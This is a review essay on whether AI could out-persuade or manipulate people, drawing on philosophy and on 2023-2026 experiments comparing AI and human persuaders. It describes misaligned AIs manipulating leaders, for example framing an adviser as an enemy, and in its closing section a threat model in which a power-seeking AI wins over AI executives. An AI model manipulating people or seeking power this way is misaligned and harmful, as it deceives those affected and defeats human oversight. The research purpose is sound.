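# Superhuman AI persuasion and manipulation as a threat to human autonomy

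## The worry as Bostrom and Shulman stated it (2020–2022)

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, values or does through communication, whether fair or unfair. Language models, AI systems that learn from huge collections of text to produce text, have led researchers to ask whether software could become more persuasive than people. They also ask how that would affect human autonomy, a person's capacity to form and revise beliefs and values through their own judgment. It is easy to confuse how persuasive an AI is, compared with a skilled human, with whether it works through a person's judgment or bypasses it. An AI that wins every argument could do so honestly, while a much less persuasive one could still deceive a lonely user.

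Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023), who both worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, stated an early, far-reaching version of the worry in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They drafted the paper in 2020, circulated it in 2022 and revised it in 2023. It is a bulleted outline of claims about a society that humans share with digital minds, meaning software that thinks and perhaps feels. Most of the claims come with little argument. Bostrom and Shulman put them forward "very tentatively" and say they are not ready to endorse them with confidence.

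### How minds could become easier to change

Part of the outline covers what Bostrom and Shulman call mental malleability. They think advanced AI could make minds easier to alter or replace, with or without the owner's consent. The proposition most relevant to living people is cautious: "Humans might be easily persuadable by powerful AIs", or by other humans who wield such AIs. New neurological technology could also give someone fairly fine control over human motivation. Digital minds would be even more exposed. An operator could rewrite their goals directly, or experiment on exact copies of one mind until an attack worked and then use it on all the copies. One reason to expect humans to be harder targets is that nobody can test an attack on a copy of a living person.

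Bostrom and Shulman also expect benefits from malleability. People could break habits and addictions they dislike, stick to patient investment plans, keep their promises, bear adversity better and enjoy life more. The harms they list come from the same abilities. Users may choose changes they do not understand. Employers, religious authorities, political movements, friends and relatives may press people to change. Governments may use coercion to instil loyalty, and criminals may manipulate and exploit their victims. They worry particularly about pressure to adopt extreme loyalty to a faction, since rival factions could respond to each other with ever more exaggerated commitment.

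### From persuasion to lock-in

Lock-in is a change of values or institutions that removes the will or the means to reverse it. Bostrom and Shulman make the personal version of the argument in a single bullet about "predictive error by ill-informed users", which can be spelled out in three steps. First, a person accepts a change of motivation without foreseeing its drawbacks. Second, the new motives last because the person now uses them to judge everything, including the change itself. Third, the person therefore doesn't want to go back, even though their earlier self would have been appalled.

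Suppose that Maria, an accountant, feels she is coasting and asks an AI coach to make her more ambitious. After a year of daily conversations she is more ambitious, but she has lost touch with her two closest friends. At the start she would have considered that a terrible loss, but she didn't foresee it because she had never resented taking an evening off. A colleague asks whether she would like her old attitude back. Judging by the values she has now, Maria considers the evenings with her friends a waste and says no. She then starts avoiding the colleague because the questions slow her down.

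An ordinary mistake is different because it leaves a person's standards unchanged. If Maria buys a bad car, she can still judge it to be bad, regret the purchase and sell it.

However, self-protection cannot be the whole harm. A smoker who loses all desire for cigarettes has no wish to go back either, and that is one of the benefits Bostrom and Shulman hope for. Unlike Maria, the smoker wanted this result beforehand and knew roughly what it involved. The argument therefore rests mainly on foresight and informed consent.

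It also applies less securely to conversation than to direct control of the brain, because Maria keeps her memories, her relatives and her old diaries, and a later conversation may undo the effects of earlier ones. To lock anything in, persuasion has to change the values by which she judges the change itself, and it has to outlast or shut out opposing influences. A shift of a few points on a question about taxes meets neither condition.

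Outside pressures matter here because an employer or a faction can supply the constant repetition and the circle of people wanting the same thing that talk alone lacks. Institutions can then also take away people's means of reversing the change. Elsewhere in the outline, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI could enforce constitutions, treaties or laws almost permanently, and that these might protect minorities or keep a tyrant in power. A government that persuaded its citizens to love it and then handed enforcement to such systems would have taken away both their wish to remove it and their means of doing so.

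Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially choices that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. They want the long-term future to depend on the outcome of careful reflection. Their proposed safeguards include stronger consent rules and guardian AIs, which would work for the user and warn about or filter another AI's attempts at influence.

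### Autonomy and manipulation

Maria says she is content. If something has gone wrong, it must be in how she became content, and philosophers have long disagreed about how to describe that kind of wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into competency conditions, which cover capacities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which require that a person's desires be in some sense their own. An influential test of authenticity is whether the person, on reflection, endorses the desires they act on. Maria passes that test easily. Critics object that manipulation may have distorted the reflection as much as the desire, and that testing the reflection by reflecting again leads to an infinite regress. Some philosophers answer that Maria's autonomy depends on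 the process that made her as she is. If they are right, nobody can settle her case without knowing what the coach did, however she feels now.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation. Both involve outputs likely to convince users to "shape, reinforce, or change their behaviours, beliefs, or preferences". Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which a person can inspect and reject. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision.

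The group, most of them at Google companies, also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Someone may have good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The outcome is bad even though the persuasion was fair. On many accounts, manipulation harms autonomy even when the result is pleasant, so evidence that an AI benefited its users would not settle whether it had manipulated them.

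Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, give a narrower philosophical account. They argue that manipulation is hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly steers another person's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Rational persuasion and coercion both happen in the open, whereas people who discover they were manipulated feel played. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the objection that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are standard examples of manipulation, yet are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts at hiding, since people can weigh an influence they know about. That reply doesn't seem to fit a teenager who gets a new phone by openly nagging for it.

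The requirement of intention is also hard to apply to AI, because it is often unclear whether a language model intends anything, and the company that trained it may have aimed only to satisfy customers. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by basing their definition on an output's means and likely effects. A workable broad definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, for example through deceit or a hidden aim. This includes open pressure as well as hidden steering.

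Even with a definition, it is hard to distinguish persuasion from manipulation in practice. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach may cite solid evidence about exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. True statements alone can also raise the problem. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna, who holds a strong pro-choice position and is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows facts about fetal development that Bob would count against her view, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks they would mislead him. Everything she tells him is accurate, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.

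Breakey calls this rational manipulation, provided that Bob has no compelling reason to expect such silence. He argues that it wrongs Bob because Bob never agreed to it and because Anna has decided for him which facts he gets to reason about. One-sidedness can be acceptable when people expect it, as they do from a salesperson or a politician, and can look elsewhere for the missing facts. A speaker who is short of time may also lead with the strongest points. By the same standard, a list of true facts could be fair from a chatbot that a campaign openly runs as its advocate, but manipulative from an assistant that the user believes is an impartial adviser.

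Some philosophers no longer draw a sharp boundary between manipulation and other kinds of influence. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, treats manipulation as a cluster of features that an influence can have to varying degrees. Jones and Bergen (2024) reach a similar view from the experimental side in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. They think there may be "no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion", and they expect people or AIs instructed to change someone's mind to use a mixture of both. An experiment that records only how far opinions moved therefore doesn't establish whether the influence respected people's autonomy.

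### Two senses of superhuman persuasion

"Superhuman" is also ambiguous. It can mean expert-surpassing persuasion, which moves people further, on average, than the best human persuaders tested. It can also mean extreme persuasion, the stronger ability that Bostrom and Shulman feared, which most people could not resist unaided. They write of "extreme AI persuasion capabilities" without saying how strong those would have to be.

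The two senses can be far apart. Researchers commonly measure persuasion as the difference in average attitude between people exposed to it and a control group, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a champion debater achieves an effect of 5 points and an AI achieves 8. The AI's effect is 60 percent larger, but a listener who began at 30, well on the opposing side, and moved by the average amount would end at 38 and still be opposed. The first experiments on language models, from 2023 on, concern the expert-surpassing sense. Success in them would show that an AI can be more persuasive than human experts, but not how much more persuasive it could become.

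Extreme persuasion also doesn't fit the definitions well. El-Sayed and colleagues describe persuasion as influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist. Influence that hardly anyone could resist would lack much of what makes persuasion tolerable, even if it still took the form of persuasion.

The extreme sense also has degrees. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AIs that pursue goals their makers did not intend, holds that such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy". For example, it might convince a leader, with evidence, that a longtime adviser was a secret enemy. The essay does not claim that an AI could make people believe that 1 + 1 = 3, and argues that AIs would probably not need that much power to reach their goals. This seems right, since a few well-placed people acting on a plausible falsehood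 could do great damage.

### What people expected before there was evidence

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) starts from a scenario by the writer Wei Dai, in which anyone could type a conclusion and a target audience into a system and get back the most convincing arguments for it. People could then hardly join a discussion without putting their values at risk. Kokotajlo labelled his essay speculation and thought the dramatic version unlikely. He expected the tools to improve slowly and defences to improve alongside them, resulting in "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". Collective epistemology here means a society's shared ability to work out what is true. He still considered this serious, because even a small decline in that ability makes a society a little worse at handling all its other problems.

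Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, drew heavily on Shulman's ideas and turned the worry into concrete tests. In the test for "highly competent persuasion", a person from a present-day industrialised society talks to an AI for as long as they want. They are told beforehand that the AI will have a simulated human appearance, that it can fabricate realistic images and video, and that it may be lying or trying to manipulate them. The AI passes if, about half the time, the person comes away trusting it above other sources and would keep choosing it for information over the next few days. Winning that much trust despite these warnings comes close to extreme persuasion.

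Barnes gave two versions of "moderately competent persuasion", and in both the AI again has to succeed with about half of people. A companion bot passes if, after some months, users have an emotional bond with it and it sways their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. Someone else must also have full control over which opinions it conveys. An assistant bot passes if it earns users' trust on everyday matters they can check, and they then rely on it for questions they cannot check, trust it more than their friends, and let it filter their news. Both versions depend on time and trust rather than unusual eloquence.

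She thought all this might be possible within five to ten years. She argued that persuasion suits machine learning because a developer can quickly find out whether an attempt worked. A developer with $100 million could pay people $20 an hour to chat and then report their opinions, and so collect about 30 million ten-minute conversations. She also noted that people had already grown attached to very weak chatbots.

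Barnes had substantial reasons for doubt. Human ancestors probably faced strong selection for manipulating others without being manipulated themselves, so there should be few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change people's behaviour on important matters. Deliberate attempts at mind control, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, had achieved little, although she suspected MKUltra was badly run. Only about 5 percent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The measurable effects of propaganda she found were around one or two percentage points of vote share, mostly from small doses. She judged the supposed effects of social media "probably overblown".

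These doubts apply mainly to persuasion by strangers in brief contact. Barnes pointed out that personal attention had always been scarce, and that friends and partners probably shape opinions far more than advertisements do. An AI that spent hours a day with someone would no longer be a stranger, and the evolutionary argument gives much less reason to expect people to resist persuasion by a companion they trust.

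She also saw that a persuader does not have to convert anyone permanently in one go, as long as the person trusts this source above others and returns before the effect wears off. This fills a gap in the lock-in argument, because repeated contact can sustain a change that would otherwise fade. She feared that persuasive AI could help ideologies across a society keep their members and be passed on more faithfully, and that parents and believers, afraid of rival AIs, would shut out opposing material. The worst outcomes she described were stable authoritarianism and groups so sealed off that they could no longer reason together.

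Barnes put the chance of highly competent persuasion at 15 percent, and of the companion and the assistant at 30 percent each. These are the chances that each ability would be technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AIs could do long-range strategic planning. After that point, she thought, persuasion would be only one of a powerful AI's many tools. She rated the threat at perhaps a tenth of the more standard danger that AIs would pursue goals of their own, and called her probabilities "very made-up numbers".

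## How AI came to out-persuade human experts (2023–2026)

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, and randomly assign them to groups. One group reads a persuasive message or talks with a persuader. A control group gets no persuasion, or chats about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the groups' average second ratings.

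Suppose 200 people rate the statement "Buses should be free" at 40 on average. Half of them talk with an AI that argues for free buses, and the other half talk with an AI about gardening. Afterwards the first group averages 52 and the second 42. The AI's effect is 10 points rather than 12, because the control group rose by 2 points without hearing any argument. If another 100 people talk with human persuaders and average 47, the humans' effect is 5 points, which is 5 less than the AI's. Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If people chose their own group, those who signed up to argue with a chatbot might have been easier to persuade.

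An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in five moved by 50 points and the rest didn't move. The second would be much closer to what Bostrom and Shulman feared.

### Messages, then conversations

The early experiments tested written messages. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022 and first circulated the results in 2023. Messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's models, raised support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2 to 4 points. Messages by ordinary people did about as well. The AI's messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points and the humans' by 3.4, while for an assault-weapons ban the figures were 1.8 and 2.4. Neither difference was statistically significant. Readers nearly always assumed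 that a human had written the AI's messages, but they rated the supposed author as better informed, more logical and less inclined to tell stories than the actual human writers.

In conversation, AI could respond to each person's own reasons for a belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was surprising because many psychologists had thought such beliefs met emotional needs and so resisted evidence.

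In June 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about problems with the paper's data and analysis. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis had not applied the screening rules as the article described them, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The three researchers submitted a corrected analysis and reported that the results kept their direction, significance and approximate size. *Science* was still evaluating it at the time of the notice. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande et al., 2026) found a similar effect for beliefs about health. The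 main finding therefore looks sound, although *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) found that AI can also raise belief in conspiracy theories when told to argue for them.

Neither of these experiments matched AI against skilled people. *This House Debates AI* tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. The AI won 51.2 percent and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants. But independent raters decided who won, and a debater can impress raters without changing anyone's mind.

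### Rough parity, on average

By the end of 2025, enough studies had directly compared AI and human persuasion for a meta-analysis. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the results of the seven studies that met its criteria, which had 17,422 participants and gave 12 estimates of the difference between AI and humans. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

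This average combines very different comparisons between AI and humans. Hölbling and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the variation between the estimates to real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the 12 estimates concern a single written message, and five of the 12 concern GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The search for studies ended in May 2025. When the researchers considered model, topic and format together, AI did better relative to humans in conversation than in single messages, but they warn that 12 estimates are too few for much confidence in that analysis.

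Even if AI only matched human persuaders, it could matter because software is cheap. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, whose experiments supplied two of the 12 comparisons. They put the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

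### What makes a model persuasive

Two large studies appeared in December 2025. The larger was *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and several universities. They had 19 models argue with British adults over 707 political positions. Simon puts the number of participants at more than 42,000. The paper's figure of 76,977 is the total for three experiments, and apparently counts people once for each experiment they joined.

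The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues then examined why some models and conversations were more persuasive than others.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, while the leading models of the time had an overall effect of roughly 10.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points, more than the team estimated a hundredfold increase in computation would add.

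The team also trained for persuasion directly, using 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the openly available models, which had started at 7.3. An earlier version of the paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the method raised a small model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, so a group without much money could build a fairly strong persuader. Barnes had expected persuasion to suit machine learning because a developer can measure whether each attempt worked.

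Personalisation, which meant giving the model a person's initial opinion or details such as age and party, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1 point. By contrast, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 with personal data beat its human opponent in 64.4 percent of the debates that did not end in a tie. This compares a personalised AI with a human, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the personal data. The 0.4-point estimate, from Hackenburg and colleagues, is a better measure of that effect and is based on far more people.

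The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which had a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from human campaigning, such as framing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Across the eight strategies tested, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

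Models that made more claims also made more false ones. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, its accuracy fell to 62 percent, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, since one model told to fabricate information made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote both December studies, told Science News that a speaker who needs a million facts will "run out of good ones" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

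### Voters in three countries

In the other study, published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes in late summer 2024 with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science News, Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump bot moved almost 4 points towards him, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris bot moved about 2.3 points towards her. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections, and voters who opposed the bot's candidate moved about 10 points. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because people there had already firmly made up their minds about two very familiar candidates.

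Few people changed how they planned to vote. The bots mostly made them feel somewhat warmer towards the candidate they opposed. Still, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the shifts exceeded the average effect of political advertising, and that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. Factual information was again among the strongest predictors of success. Bots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told every bot to stick to the facts. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects did not depend on hiding the attempt.

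### AI against champions and professionals

The 2025 studies compared AI with no message or neutral material. In June 2026, a team with several of the same members published a direct comparison with skilled human persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which they later extended with a follow-up survey. They ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI persuaders were leading models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

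In the first three experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy questions with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The team tried to give the humans a good chance. Before the main experiments, they held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 132 ordinary online workers as a baseline. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and the team paid them for about eight hours of research. Tournament winners and debaters earned a bonus for each conversation based on their performance relative to the AI, and the best could win £1,000. The 19 professional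 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
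| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Selection and training helped, since the debaters achieved nearly twice the effect of the ordinary workers, but they still fell well short of the AI. Because these averages could hide a few exceptional individuals, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the same two experiments. The AI also led on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 subgroups of listeners.

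Coaching was a serious attempt to close the gap. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and read the instructions it had received. They saw how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place. They came back writing longer messages with about 54 percent more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by about 1 point, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI conversations in the same experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. (The 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

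### Speed, length and the number of claims

Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AIs down and aimed for an average message of 51 words. The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the team adjusted it every day to bring the running average back toward 51.

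Even when limited to human speed and length, the AI tied with the coached champion debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about ±1.7. So the AI's lead did not come from better word choice or a better understanding of listeners, at least not to any degree that remained once it lost its advantage in speed and length.

The researchers think the number of claims explains the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so an increase from 10 to 20 was associated with about the same gain as an increase from 20 to 40. Once they took the number of claims into account, humans and AI no longer clearly differed.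 Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their enjoyment by only about half as much.

This is good evidence, but weaker than the evidence that speed and length matter, because the team randomly assigned the restriction, whereas the number of claims varied along with everything else about a message. The team also doesn't know why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

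Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. False claims also left people feeling they had learned something. Accuracy varied considerably between models, and some models were more accurate than the human persuaders.

These results complicate the idea of rational persuasion, which relies on evidence that a person can inspect and reject. Listeners could reject what the AI told them, but they heard 37 claims in about 15 minutes, had little time to inspect any of them, and were poor at spotting the false ones. An AI can therefore persuade people with what looks like reasoned argument while giving them little opportunity to check the reasons.

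### Donations, and what remained months later

The fourth experiment tested whether people would give up real money, rather than just move a slider. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The team told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. However, people part with a £1 bonus more easily than with their savings or their vote.

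The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later. The researchers registered their plans in advance for the original experiments but not for this follow-up, so its results deserve somewhat less weight.

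The remaining 1.9 points suggest that some people did change their minds rather than just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, though this is nowhere near lock-in. But Barnes's point about repeated contact still applies, because a persuader who returns before the effect wears off doesn't need each conversation to have a lasting effect. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

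### How far the result reaches

The experiments covered only text, the medium language models handle best. A canvasser or a lawyer in court can also use their voice, face and reputation. The chat system blocked pasting and prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, which kept out AI-written text but may have slowed the humans down. No experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians took part.

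The listeners were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. Outside an experiment, many people would close the chat window, and Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. The persuaders were also strangers to their listeners and didn't have months to earn their trust. A doctor or an old friend might do much better than a champion debater.

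Within those limits, the 2026 results meet the standard for expert-surpassing persuasion, but they do not show extreme persuasion. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans, depending on the group. The AI's advantage is large, but someone who starts just below the middle of the scale needs only a small shift to count as a supporter, and slightly more than half of the opponents did not become supporters.

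## Persuasion in ordinary use, and when it becomes manipulation (2026)

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss an issue with a stranger, often for 15 minutes. Most people use chatbots for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet or planning a meal. Persuasion that depends on a long argument about public policy could therefore be rare in daily life, even if its effect in the laboratory is large.

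### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in a preregistered experiment. The first group spent eight weeks with a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

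The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average, and researchers use it to compare results from different scales. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25, the covert effect would be a little under 1 point and the open conversation's effect would be 9 points. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert effect was equivalent to 1 percentage point and the open conversation's effect to 21.

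One open conversation therefore had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. If the groups were roughly equal in size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.034, so the covert chatbot may have had no effect. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

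This is the most direct evidence so far against the fear that an assistant could quietly change its users' politics. But it covers only one economic policy and one chatbot design. The average also depends on both how often the policy came up and how far each exchange moved people. If a typical user mentioned it once in eight weeks, we can infer little from the result about someone who asks about politics every day. The chatbot also had to argue against opinions people already held, whereas a company could slant its assistant's answers about a local candidate the user had never heard of.

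Timing may also have widened the gap. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had little time to fade before the final survey.

### The difficulty of getting people to listen

Shortly before the trial appeared, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) made the sceptical argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, which calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". The experiments give the AI advantages that a doorstep canvasser lacks. Participants have volunteered their attention, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their opinions very strongly. They also read long, well-organised paragraphs from a source they tend to trust.

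Simon agrees that attention is the main obstacle, and adds that changing a view someone already holds is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit good uses of persuasive AI, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories, as much as harmful ones. The Chinese site Huxiu's commentary on a *Science* news feature, *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

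Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it gives no information about people who would have closed the window. However, the cost estimate that Simon cites includes the expense of reaching people, and AI was still cheaper per persuaded voter than traditional campaigning. Scarce attention makes AI persuasion less effective but doesn't necessarily remove AI's advantage over the alternatives.

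### AI in the 2026 midterm campaigns

The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave campaigns a chance to use AI chatbots on voters who had not volunteered. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, whose campaign used chatbots to text voters although he called himself "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns give these chatbots approved material and instructions for engaging people. One system can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

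NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that companies train bots to sound like the candidate, and that campaigns use what voters tell the bots to shape later messages. Some people in the texting business expected this to transform campaigning, while others thought political texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI would not improve.

The response figures support the pessimists. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that 1.7 percent of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbots, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If that campaign texted 100,000 people, about 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay that long. If each long conversation worked as well as the open one in Kalla's trial, which had an effect of 21 percentage points, the campaign would change the minds of about 36 to 71 people. Counting everyone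 who replied would raise the number to about 360, which is generous because votes are harder to change than opinions on a policy.

Those numbers are small, but a few hundred votes can decide a close local race. The reply rate is hard to judge without knowing how many voters answer texts from human volunteers, who cannot send nearly as many.

Tadepalli's other election evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, which they acknowledged were not very effective. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of the spending and lost heavily. He reasons that if AI messages had been changing minds, Republicans should have done better than polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. However, an advertisement cannot answer a viewer's objections, so this is little evidence about whether conversations with AI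 persuade people. Polls would also already reflect any advertisements that people had seen before answering, and too many other things affect a national election for this comparison to detect a one-point effect.

He also points to covert foreign campaigns that used ChatGPT, which also struggled to find an audience. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such a campaign spreads. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

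All this is strong evidence against the idea that campaigns are already capable of extreme persuasion, since a party with a tool most people could not resist would be very unlikely to have lost so badly. It doesn't rule out a modest advantage among the few people who do reply.

### When a small advantage might be enough

The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power could succeed by persuading far fewer people than the millions an election requires. Lenin and Napoleon took control of states with human abilities, and an AI could cultivate many potential allies at once, then concentrate on those who were making progress. The essay treats the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets because they tend to expect good outcomes from AI, may be biased towards a system they helped to create, and lead companies whose models write software used almost everywhere.

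Basic probability supports part of this. Suppose an AI has a 5 percent chance of winning over any one executive or official. If it approaches 20 of them and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

The calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences. In practice, an executive who noticed it could warn the other 19. The essay begins with a friend's similar objection that people adapt to new tricks in a way that software does not. One reader added that Charles Manson controlled his followers through drugs and power games as well as words, which makes cult leaders a poor guide to what text can do. The experiments on ordinary volunteers don't settle the question, because a minister has advisers and may be used to people who want something.

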